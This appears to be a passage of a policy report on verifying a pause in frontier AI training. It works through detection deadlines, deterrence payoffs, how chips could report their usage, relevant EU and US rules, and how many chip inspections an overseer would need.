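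The catch-up time shrinks even if both sides comply. It falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. The models stay where they were, but in Gan's scenario computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more chips with which to cover the same distance. (Its research speed doubles only once a year, because Gan assumes that quadrupling the chips merely doubles the speed.)

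A detection standard that is adequate when an agreement begins could therefore become inadequate later. In Gan's example, a follower cheats a year into the pause and the leader finds out ten months later. That meets a one-year standard, which was short enough at the start of the agreement, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the leader found out.

The result depends heavily on who the follower is. Gan also considers one that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it. For this follower, the catch-up time in months is

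T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−6γ)) × e^(−γd)],

where *d* is the number of months since the pause began and *γ* is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, ln 2/12 or about 0.058. The table converts both cases into days and subtracts the 21 days of other delays from the example.

| Time since the pause began | Catch-up time, main case | Interval must be shorter than | Catch-up time, equal computing power | Interval must be shorter than |
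|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 days | 344 days | 134 days | 113 days |
| 1 year | 262 days | 241 days | 72 days | 51 days |
| 2 years | 175 days | 154 days | 37 days | 16 days |

Quarterly reports would be fast enough in the main case for at least two years. Against a rival with equal computing power, they would be fast enough only at first. The leader would need monthly reports after one year and fortnightly reports after two. In the five-year pause that the forecasting group AI Futures Project has proposed, this rival's catch-up time would fall to 19 days after three years. The other delays add up to 21 days, so even instant reporting would be too slow.

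Fourteen days may also be too little time to restart a frontier programme whose chips are serving customers and whose staff have moved to other projects. If the restart takes 60 days, the other delays total 67 days, and the leader cannot respond in time to a rival of equal computing power that cheats two years into the pause. For longer agreements, Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time, an earlier scheduled restart, or other safeguards. Negotiators could write the tightening standard into a treaty by shortening the reporting intervals each year.

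### Deterring a violation that would probably succeed

Gan also calculates how likely discovery must be to deter a violation. In his example, each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not respond. If the other country catches the violation in time, both return to racing and the violator receives 1.0.

Let *q* be the chance that the other side catches it in time. Cheating does not pay if

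1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5,

which means that q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. A country that expects these payoffs would comply even though it would probably get away with cheating.

A 32% chance of detection can be enough to deter a government that weighs the odds, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. It might cheat because its leaders misjudge the odds or value victory more than Gan assumes. An overseer that wants a realistic chance of stopping the violation therefore needs a chance of detection much higher than 32%.

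The required chance of catching a violation also depends on what the country would gain from it. If a successful violation were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the other side would have to catch 83% of attempts. Governments would value a violation roughly this highly if they believed that the first country with a much stronger AI would dominate the others.

Gan treats discoveries as random events that occur at an average rate of *m* per month. The chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is

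1 − e^(−mw).

With a 12-month window, a 32% chance of detection requires a rate of 0.0319 a month, or an average wait of about 31 months. To limit successful violations to 10%, the overseer would need a rate of 0.19 a month, six times as high, and an average wait of about five months.

Countries may not accept this monitoring, however. In the example, it lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly detection rate. Without that reduction, cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. At the start of the pause, this rate gives a 49% chance of catching a violation in time. Under these assumptions, the countries could deter cheating but would refuse a system that reliably stopped it.

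As the catch-up time falls, deterrence requires more monitoring. Voluntary cooperation becomes impossible after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. By two years, the required monitoring rate reaches 0.067 per month, which is more monitoring than either country will pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8, after which the scheduled restart would come before the follower could catch up. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

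If the leader takes two months to respond, cooperation lasts 10.9 months, compared with 18.9 months if it responds at once. A country could try to compensate for a slow response with better monitoring, but keeping staff and chips ready to restart may be cheaper.

At the start, a rival with equal computing power requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the follower in the main case, which is again more than either side would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the two sides could at least begin an agreement.

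Usage records differ from the random discoveries in Gan's calculation. A complete report might reveal a large run with a probability far above 32%, but it can't help the overseer respond if it arrives after the rival has caught up. The calculation probably fits hidden clusters better, since an overseer learns about them irregularly, through intelligence or informants. For chips that report their usage, the overseer should first make sure that D + A is shorter than W, and can then consider whether sampling only some of the chips would still deter the operator.

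The specific dates and percentages are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs himself and has no evidence for how much governments value control over AI. The six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. He also leaves out false findings of violations, which could lead a country to restart a race without cause. The general argument is more robust than the specific figures. If computing power keeps growing while the models don't improve, a country has less time to respond to a violation the later it occurs in the pause.

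Gan's assumption that a country would gain from a temporary lead is more doubtful. In his main case, the follower can overtake the paused leader and still lose the race, because the leader restarts on schedule with faster research and reaches the most advanced level first. Being overtaken therefore seriously harms the leader only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack or to force concessions.

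The leader may also prefer not to respond. Gan's payoffs assume a lower risk of catastrophe than the scenario behind his model, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower knows this. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race safe enough. Until then, the leader would not act on any report, however early it arrived.

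## Sending usage records continuously or in batches

In the worked example, sending records continuously lets the overseer stop a run only one day earlier than uploading them daily. That day matters little unless a cluster can cross the threshold within a few days. The choice therefore depends mostly on other differences, such as how much each method reveals about the operator's work and what happens when a connection fails.

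### How a stream works

A streaming chip repeats the same four steps, perhaps once a minute.

1. The chip's firmware reads its counters and writes a record containing the readings, the time, the chip's identity and a serial number.
2. The chip signs the record with a private key, so that the overseer can check which chip produced it and whether anybody has changed it since.
3. The chip sends the record to the overseer's server.
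4. The server checks the signature and returns a signed acknowledgement with the same serial number.

Some chips lack the hardware to manage the logging themselves. Shavit suggests permanently pairing such a chip with the ordinary processor in its server, which would manage it instead.

The overseer can see from the serial numbers within minutes that a record is missing, but not why. An operator could unplug a cable and blame the network. Under Shavit's strict option, the chip must wait for the server's acknowledgement before resuming work, so unplugging the cable also stops the chip. The server has to sign the acknowledgement, or the operator could set up a fake server. The serial number prevents the operator from replaying an old acknowledgement.

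Waiting for replies can slow a training run considerably. Chips in a run exchange results about once a second, so when one chip pauses, the others soon have to wait for it. In Shavit's example, each chip logs only about once every ten days, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would still have a pause every nine seconds. If each chip instead sent a usage record every minute, on its own schedule, and waited a tenth of a second for the reply, there would be about 1,700 pauses a second and the run would hardly advance. If all the chips paused at the same moment, they would lose less than 0.2% of their time. Shavit's chips have to log at random moments to prevent operators from swapping the weights. A counter that adds up all the work since the last record doesn't need that protection, so the chips can report together.

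A less strict version would let the chips keep running before the acknowledgement arrives and stop them only if none came within, say, an hour. In an hour, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 1.4% of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the overseer would lose very little.

Compulsory acknowledgements also make every monitored chip depend on the overseer's server to keep running. A server that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. At the chip prices used earlier, 100,000 idle H100s cost roughly $90,000 an hour, so without an allowance for outages this cluster would lose about $800,000 a year, and every other monitored cluster would stop at the same time. An attacker could also stop them all by disabling the server, and a foreign overseer could do so by not replying. Governments would have the same objection to chip licences that a rival must sign. Between rival states, a stream without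 compulsory acknowledgements seems more realistic. If a chip stopped sending records, it would keep running while the overseer asked why.

### How a batch works

In a batch system, the chip takes and signs the same readings but stores them. At the end of the day or month, a computer at the data centre adds them up for each chip or each job, signs the totals and uploads them. It could also upload every reading, which would give the overseer the same data as a stream, but later.

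The records stay in the operator's building until the upload. The operator can't forge a reading without the chip's private key, but it could delete one. To reveal deletions, each record can include a *hash* of the previous record, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anybody alters the original. The hashes link the records into a chain, which breaks if one is deleted. An operator that had extracted the key from a chip could still rebuild the whole chain before the end of the month.

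Sending the hashes early would prevent this. Shavit's chips send only a hash, which is enough to check the original when the overseer later asks for it. A chip could likewise send a 32-byte hash of its usage records every hour and keep the records themselves for the monthly upload. If the operator changed the records before the upload, they would no longer match the hashes. Because usage records are fairly predictable, an overseer might guess their content early by hashing likely values until one matched. The chip can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and revealing the number only with the record.

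Sending hashes of the records early doesn't warn the overseer any sooner, because it can't read the records themselves until the upload. Neither early hashes nor continuous streaming of the records can correct a reading that was false when the chip took it.

An operator who sends records in batches could also put off a firmware update until shortly before an upload, running chips without proper logging until then. Shavit describes this tactic for inspections and suggests having chips prove at an earlier time that they have the right firmware. A stream can include that proof in every record, and a batch system could send it with the hourly hashes.

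### How much data the chips send

Suppose each of 100,000 chips sends 200 bytes a minute. This is enough for nine counter readings of 8 bytes each, the time, the chip's identity, a serial number and a 64-byte signature. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the cluster sends

100,000 × 200 × 1,440 = 28.8 billion bytes,

or about 29 GB a day. The next table repeats the calculation for other frequencies.

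| Each chip sends 200 bytes every | Data per day | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1,728 GB | 160 Mbit/s |
| Minute | 28.8 GB | 2.7 Mbit/s |
| Hour | 0.48 GB | 0.04 Mbit/s |
| Day | 0.02 GB | 0.002 Mbit/s |

The stream of one record a minute needs less bandwidth than streaming a high-definition film. A US Commerce Department proposal (Federal Register, 2024) defines a large computing cluster partly by connections of more than 300 Gbit/s between its machines. One such connection could carry more than 100,000 of these streams. Even Rahman and Tajdari's once-a-second readings would use only a tiny part of its capacity. The chip could also analyse its own readings and send only the result.

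An overseer monitoring ten million chips would receive about 2.9 TB a day at one record per chip per minute, and would store roughly a thousand terabytes a year. A large cloud company handles far more than that, so bandwidth does not limit the choice between continuous and batched sending. However, if a site has no outside connection, its records must stay there until somebody collects them. A one-way link could carry records out of such a site without letting anything in, but the overseer couldn't use it to acknowledge receiving them.

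### Staff, networks and secrets

If 100,000 chips each produce one record a minute, they produce 144 million a day, which is too many for people to read. Software would search the records, and people would respond to its alarms. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness. If the office closes at five on Friday and opens at nine on Monday, an alarm can wait 64 hours, far longer than the day that continuous reporting is meant to save. An overseer that can't afford both should probably pay for round-the-clock staff before continuous reporting.

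A stream also needs a connection that is always open, so attackers always have a route to try. If the chips must wait for acknowledgements, messages also have to travel into the data centre. A monthly upload can need a connection for only minutes, or a courier can carry the records on a disk. The overseer's server is a more valuable target if it shows what every monitored company is doing at that moment. Even the quarterly notices the Commerce Department proposed would have contained what the department called extremely sensitive information, and it asked for advice on how to collect and store them.

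Minute-by-minute records show when a large run starts, how often it fails and when it ends. A rival that saw a 90-day job finish could guess that a new model would appear within a month or two. Daley warns that even a series of totals may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these records with data on power use, satellite images and hiring, and reanalyse them years later with better software.

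Daley expects this fear to reinforce itself. An operator that worries about spying sends less data, which makes the overseer less certain and leads it to demand more access. He wants the operator to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. But he considers it still conjecture whether any such design would work against a hostile state, and no agreement can control what intelligence services infer from other sources.

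A domestic regulator has less reason to exploit a developer's secrets, though it could still leak them to competitors. In the United States, the content of the records also affects whether a regulator can legally require them. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, considers it constitutional to require objective measurements, such as processing power used or training time, but argues that requiring a cloud company to look into its customers' encrypted data may violate the Constitution's protections against unreasonable searches and compelled speech. Usage records are mostly objective measurements.

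### Hiding details from the overseer

The simplest protection is to deliver the records late. If the overseer receives them after 30 days, a rival can't use them to predict a release next week. But every day of deliberate delay adds a day to D. With the example's 21 days of other delays and a deadline of 29 days, the reporting interval and the deliberate delay together must stay under 8 days. Delay also does little to protect research methods, which can remain valuable for much longer than a month.

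Summing usage records removes detail but need not delay them for long. A daily total hides the failures and restarts within that day and delays the overseer by at most one day. Adding up usage across all the chips in a data centre is riskier. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day whether they train one model or run a thousand experiments. The overseer would have to ask the operator which it was doing, which would lengthen the confirmation stage. A total for each job, with the number of chips that worked on it together, would avoid most of this delay but reveal more about how the developer organises its research.

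A threshold-only alert reveals the least. A device at the data centre adds up the operations in each job and sends a short signed message every hour, reporting only whether any job has passed the alert level. It must send the message even when no job has, because otherwise the overseer could not tell whether all was well or somebody had cut the cable.

No single chip can produce this alert, since each of the 100,000 chips performs only a small part of the run and has no data on the rest. The device that produces it needs data from the whole cluster, and both sides must trust it to determine which chips are working on the same job. If it wrongly splits one large run into ten small ones, the overseer has no other data that would reveal the mistake, so the chips should keep their detailed records in case the overseer later has a reason to ask for them.

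For rented chips, the cloud company can track usage. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a US scheme modelled on banks' identity checks. Cloud companies would verify customers who use more than a set amount of computing, keep records, and report any who match a high-risk profile. The companies could monitor usage continuously without giving the government continuous access to the data. They can also cut off access at any time, whereas a country can't take back a chip it has exported.

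Egan and Heim recognise that the companies would have to cooperate to catch customers who try to evade the threshold. They also suggest that large technology firms could monitor their own chip use. This is a weaker safeguard, because a company hiding a forbidden run would have to report itself.

### Reporting intervals in law

The intervals in current and proposed laws mostly apply to notices from developers and cloud companies. An overseer can compare an operator's notices of planned runs with its usage reports, which describe what its chips have done. A large job that appears only in the usage reports deserves attention. Notices can be infrequent if operators have to send them early enough, but usage reports have to arrive quickly because an operator planning a forbidden run won't announce it.

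The EU's AI Act requires developers to give notice of models that meet its threshold without delay, and within two weeks at most. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, keeps this limit. The two weeks begin when the model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. According to the Act's introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers set computing aside in advance and can therefore know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. An honest developer should usually be able to give notice before its run crosses the threshold.

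The two weeks allowed for notice could still be a problem in a dispute. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation crosses 10²⁵ FLOP on the third day. If the developer claims that it hadn't expected this, its notice is not due until day 17, when the run would be at nearly six times the threshold. An overseer monitoring the chips would see the crossing but have to wait two weeks before treating a missing notice as a clear breach, unless it could prove that the developer had known earlier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also ties these duties to placing a model on the EU market, so a developer that trains a model only for its own use may not owe a notice at all.

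Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the FAQ. These reports may reveal that a known model is dangerous, but developers file them after something goes wrong, often long after training, so an overseer should not count on them to find a run in progress.

The Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024 would have required American companies to file quarterly notices, due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Companies would have had to declare any plans for the next six months to carry out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP or to acquire a cluster rated above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s calculating with 16-bit numbers. The department would then have sent detailed questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and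 7 days to clarify a complete one.

Under this schedule, the department could receive notice of a run planned far ahead months before it started. But if a company decided on 16 April to begin a 90-day run the next day, its notice would not be due until 15 July, one day before the run ended, and its answers to the department's questions could arrive a month later. The department could have avoided this delay by requiring a new notice whenever plans changed.

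The department estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report, and that their reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 83 hours per quarterly report if all 15 file. People can't write such reports every day, but chips can send usage records automatically, so a quarterly schedule that suits written reports isn't a good guide to how often chips should send records.

The proposal never took effect. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as not finalised. It rested on the executive order of October 2023, and an official notice on govinfo, the US government's document site, confirms that the order was revoked. The department also relied on the Defense Production Act, an older law that lets the president demand information from industry,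 so a later government could presumably revive the idea.

An earlier proposal, from January 2024, was closer to Egan and Heim's scheme. It would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have contained the customer's name, address, payment method and internet addresses. Lu objects that the companies would also have had to judge what a model could do, which they can't determine from usage figures alone. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* also describes an annual certificate in which each company would have confirmed its identity checks. A yearly certificate may show that a company has a procedure, but it would be far too slow for finding a run. The proposal rested on two executive orders, and the one on AI was revoked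 in 2025.

The United States has since adopted a different rule for rented chips. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that, from 16 November 2026, overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China and Russia must identify their end users. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to such companies. One of the rule's limits is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Data centres may therefore have to identify customers that rent far fewer chips than a fast run needs.

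Congress may go further and let the Commerce Department license remote access itself. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would do this. The Senate had not passed it by November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

| Rule or proposal | What the authority receives | When | Status in late 2026 |
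|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice | Notice of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | In force |
| EU AI Act, incidents | Reports of serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force |
| US proposal, September 2024 | Notice of planned runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and of large clusters | Quarterly, covering the next six months | Not finalised, underlying order revoked |
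| US cloud proposal, January 2024 | Reports of foreign customers' training runs, and certificates about identity checks | When such a run occurs; yearly for certificates | Proposal, one of two underlying orders revoked |
| US rule on remote access | Licence applications and the identity of end users | Mainly before export or access | In force since 16 November 2026 |

None of these measures appears to require regular records of chip usage. An overseer that wanted such records would have to decide how often to collect them, with little precedent to guide it.

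### Daily totals with an early alert

A mixed design can give the overseer most of the speed of a continuous stream while revealing much less. The chips would record their activity every minute, and the detailed records would stay in the data centre, with only hourly hashes of them sent out. The overseer would also receive a daily total for each large job, and an immediate alert when a job reached some fraction of the compute threshold. It could then demand the detailed records for suspicious days. This fits Daley's call for a rapid way to challenge doubtful activity, and the operator wouldn't have to hand over its whole history.

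The right fraction depends on how long the overseer needs after the alert. Let *t* be the cluster's crossing time and *f* the fraction of the threshold at which the alert goes out. At constant speed, the overseer then has (1 − f)t left before the run crosses the threshold. This must be longer than the time for analysis, confirmation and action, so

f < 1 − (p + c + A)/t.

The worked example uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and 40% utilisation. In it, p + c + A is 19 days, which the table compares with the 17 hours the automatic pause described earlier would take.

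| H100 chips, or their equivalent | Crossing time | Latest alert with 19 days of checking and action | Latest alert with an automatic pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 181 days | 89% of the threshold | 99% |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 34% | 97% |
| 250,000 | 12 days | No alert is early enough | 93% |
| 760,000 | 3.8 days | No alert is early enough | 81% |

These figures include no safety margin. If the operator of the 100,000 chips used 8-bit numbers and reached 60% utilisation, the run would cross the threshold in under ten days, and an alert at 34% would leave the overseer about six days.

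In the worked example, the alert would often add nothing. The overseer's software detects a large run after two days, so a daily report would reveal it by day 3, whereas a cluster of 100,000 chips doesn't reach 34% of the threshold until day 10. The alert is useful mainly when the software misses a disguised run. To catch such a run, the counter has to include every large job on connected chips, whatever the operator claims it is for.

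An immediate alert also helps with very large clusters. A site with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s reaches a tenth of the threshold in nine hours. By the time a daily total arrived, the site could be a quarter of the way to the threshold.

A lower alert level gives earlier warning but also flags more lawful runs. An alert set at 34% of 10²⁶ FLOP would have gone off for Llama 3.1 but not for GPT-4. Shavit's method of setting the alert at half the limit has the same drawback. Advance notices can reduce the extra work of checking lawful runs. If an operator had declared a run and its size, the overseer could ignore the first alert and check only if the run exceeded the declared size.

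Two alert levels would allow a softer response. At 10% of the threshold, the overseer could ask the operator about the job. At 50%, the chips would pause unless the overseer had cleared the job. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the first level after about 3 days and the second after about 14, which leaves 11 or 12 days for questions. The operator would have a good reason to answer quickly, since idle chips are expensive.

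At the 760,000-chip site, the two alerts come only about 37 hours apart. A regulator could hardly question the company, check its answers and reach a fair decision in that time, so on clusters of this size the regulator would need to approve large runs before they start.

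## Collecting usage records at inspection visits

Streamed and uploaded records are only as reliable as the chips that produce them, and the operator keeps those chips in its own building for years. MIRI's *Summary*, a short overview of verification methods, warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a current chip's private key and use it to fake the chip's location. The attacker could presumably also use the key to sign false usage records that the overseer's server would accept.

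Shavit therefore has inspectors examine some chips in person even if all of them report remotely, since the damage from most physical attacks would still be visible months later. A large run uses thousands of chips, and a suspicious log or signs of tampering on any one of them is enough to expose the run. Inspectors would probably miss an attack that leaves no damage, such as one that exploits a firmware flaw. Shavit also considers that a chipmaker and an operator might together build a hidden way to turn off the logging.

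The inspector first checks that the chip's serial number matches the one the overseer asked to see, which also shows that the operator has not secretly resold the chip. The inspector then reads the log and looks for tampering. An operator that does not want inspectors in its data centre can take out the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical hardware, before first use and periodically afterwards.

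Without the log, inspectors would learn little about training from the visit, because forbidden computation leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from permitted computation, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out.

### How a chip takes a fingerprint of a training run

A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so developers split its weights among many chips. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware pauses each chip at random moments and saves a copy of that chip's share of the weights, called a *weight snapshot*, to the operator's storage. The firmware also calculates a hash of the snapshot and keeps it in the chip's protected memory until an inspector reads it.

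After reading a hash, the overseer asks the operator for the weights that match it. The operator must also have a *training transcript*, which contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate weights. The overseer tests the transcript by rerunning short parts of the training on a cluster that both sides trust. The cluster reports only whether the results match, so the overseer never sees the data or the weights.

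A verified transcript reveals the size of the run, which a single chip's usage record cannot. It would also help stop operators from declaring one long run as several short ones, because Shavit would require every run to start from random weights produced by a known method.

Parts of this scheme did not exist when Shavit proposed it in 2023. Researchers had already found ways to fake transcripts that passed earlier tests, and he left the design of a secure test to future work. He also saw no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. Rahman and Tajdari's software may now help tell these uses apart, although it does much worse on disguised work. The scheme can rule out forbidden runs only on the chips the operator has enrolled.

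### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips that inspectors must examine in each round:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × T_m / T.

The letters are his, so *s*, *p* and *f* have different meanings here than in the earlier formulas.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips inspected in each round | To be calculated |
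| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run | 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| a | FLOP per chip per day, for an H100 at its full rated speed | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Length of the run | 90 days |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Time between rounds of inspection | 30 days |

The run needs H/(aT) chips, here about 16,300, so a randomly chosen chip has about a one-in-six chance of having taken part. A chip that took part has a 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, chance of having saved at least one snapshot in 30 days. Each inspection therefore has a 15.5% chance of finding evidence, and about 14 inspections give a 90% chance of finding it at least once. Three rounds fit into the run, so inspectors must check an average of 4.6 chips a round, or about 55 a year.

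With a round every 10 days, the formula gives about 86 inspected chips a year, because only 63% of the chips involved save a snapshot within 10 days. Most of this increase arises because the formula cautiously counts only the snapshots from a single interval, although the chips also keep older ones. If the overseer counts those too, it must inspect about 53 chips a year with 30-day intervals and 56 with 10-day intervals, so more frequent rounds require more trips but hardly any more inspected chips.

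Chips write ordinary usage records all the time, so every chip in the run holds evidence, and about 52 chip inspections a year are enough at any interval.

Small runs are much harder to find this way. For an operator with 100,000 chips, Shavit's Table 1 lists 24,300 inspections a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, which used about 1/400 of the computation in the example.

For a 30-day run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Table 1 also gives 60 inspections a year for 100,000 chips, but Equation 1 gives about 45 with the same numbers. The paper's Appendix B does not explain the difference. Its formula is the same except that T/T_m is rounded up to a whole number, which changes nothing when T and T_m are both 30 days.

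The table was probably calculated using −x in place of log(1 − x), which is a close approximation for small values of *x* and gives 60 here. This would also explain why the table lists 7 inspections a year for a run that would need about 3,800 chips in 30 days when the operator owns only 1,000. In that case, the exact formula would require the logarithm of a negative number. The approximation always gives too many inspections, so an overseer that relied on the table would waste some effort but would not miss more runs.

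Operators cannot easily escape detection by changing the size of the cluster. Shavit finds that spreading a run over fewer chips and a longer time lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes a hundred times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance. The formula also assumes that chips run at full speed, so the run uses as few chips as possible and is hardest to detect. At 40% utilisation, the 90-day run would occupy about 41,000 chips, and the overseer would need to inspect only about 19 chips a year.

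Several operators could still pool their chips, each contributing a small share. A government might force its companies to do this. Shavit proposes that an international overseer treat all operators as one and sample from all the world's chips, which takes far more inspections.

### Finding the run before it ends

The equation gives a 90% chance of detection within T_m days of the end of the run. In the example, if the run starts right after an inspection, the chance of having detected it is 54% on day 30, 78% on day 60 and 90% on day 90, by which time the operator has finished training. If the run's length is not a whole number of inspection intervals, detection can take another interval, which Shavit leaves out of the formula for simplicity.

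The delay is longer still if *H* is the legal limit, because the scheme reliably catches only runs of twice that size. The 90 days in the example are then the second half of a 180-day run. To cover every run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the overseer can set *H* to half that amount and the run length to 45 days. This smaller run uses the same number of chips for half as long, and the number of inspections doubles to about 111 a year.

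Inspectors can find the run before it reaches the limit if the overseer sets a still lower target and uses Shavit's rolling checks. Suppose the 16,300 chips would reach the limit on day 90, and the target is a third of the limit. The run passes the target on day 30, and every snapshot taken after that gives inspectors reason to ask questions. If they examine two chips every three days, they have a 90% chance of finding such a snapshot by day 60. Analysis, confirmation and action take 19 days in the worked example, so the run would then stop by day 79.

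The overseer does not know when a run will start, so it has to keep up this pace all year. That takes about 240 inspections, more than four times as many as the original scheme. Baker assumes that inspecting one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, 240 inspections would take up less than 0.1% of the cluster's annual capacity, worth about $500,000 at the chip prices used earlier. The interruptions would be minor compared with the hardware failures that a cluster this size already has every half hour or so.

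To catch a faster run, inspectors can check fewer chips but must visit more often. If all 100,000 chips work on one run at 40% utilisation, any of them can provide the evidence, but inspectors must visit weekly to meet the 29-day deadline, the same interval as for uploads. The largest clusters cross the threshold in days, which is too fast for any practical schedule of visits.

### How many inspectors the world would need

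Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere on Earth. He assumes ten million AI chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. For a 90% chance of detection within 30 days of the end of a run, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. He expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 a year, especially if operators send the chips to a central site. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

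The number of inspections grows almost in proportion to the world's total computing power and falls as the threshold rises. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 23 inspectors could cover the same ten million chips. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent growth rate of quarterly additions, the 232 inspectors would become 580 after one year. These figures don't include the staff who check transcripts.

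Baker reached a similar conclusion with a simpler formula. If a violation takes M of the world's N chips, the overseer has to inspect

log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

chips in each round. Baker assumes that a violation occupies between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, and deliberately sets the world total very high, at 2.5 billion. One round a year with a 90% chance of detection then takes between 58,000 and 580,000 inspections. He estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its physical inventories, besides checking 25,000 seals.

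Hiring may be harder than these totals suggest. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors for nuclear and chemical treaties earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At the inspectors' rates, 232 people would cost only $19 million to $30 million a year. Most would read serial numbers and look for damage, which doesn't require a machine-learning engineer. But an agency would also need some people who can judge a suspicious transcript, and AI companies would want to hire them too.

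### Yearly, monthly, surprise and resident inspection

Besides how often visits happen, a treaty's inspection clauses can differ in how much inspectors may see, who inspects (the parties or an independent body), and whether visits happen automatically or only on request (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026).

The table compares four arrangements for one data centre with 100,000 chips. It assumes that inspectors collect complete usage records at each visit, and it includes the 21 days of other delays from the worked example. The staffing figures are rough estimates based on nuclear practice.

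| Arrangement | Longest wait | Worst-case total | Staff | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly visit | 365 days | 386 days | Up to ten people for one or two weeks | Low, since the operator can prepare |
| Monthly visit | 30 days | 51 days | A small team, twelve times a year | Moderate |
| One surprise visit per calendar month | 61 days | 82 days | The same team, always ready to travel | High, since the operator must open its doors within hours |
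| Resident inspectors | 1 day | 22 days | About 30 people living nearby | Very high |

Yearly visits are normal in nuclear inspection. According to an IAEA publication that Baker quotes, inspectors take a full physical inventory of most of about 700 facilities once a year, and the inventory at a large facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days. An overseer of AI chips can inspect a random sample in much less time.

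An operator that knows the dates of monthly visits can prepare for them. Older IAEA agreements required inspectors to give 24 hours' notice, while newer ones allow two hours or less in some cases. Two hours would hardly be enough to remove thousands of servers, but it might be enough to delete unprotected logs. Baker also suggests posting inspectors at the exits, so that nobody can move chips out of a room before the others search it. Sites might also have to keep newly delivered chips for a minimum time, so that an operator can't claim it has just shipped away the chips the inspectors asked for.

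Completely random visits leave some long gaps. If inspectors have a one-in-thirty chance of arriving on any given day, they come about once a month on average, but roughly one run in ten would go more than 69 days without a visit. In the worked example, that is too late to stop a 90-day run. Choosing one random day in every calendar month limits the gap to 61 days, from the first day of one month to the last day of the next.

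Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also consider *challenge inspections*, which a party can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. The IAEA could demand similar special inspections of suspicious sites under its older agreements, but Baker reports that it rarely did, because states expected it to have credible evidence of a violation first. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states tend not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual activity in the monitoring data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

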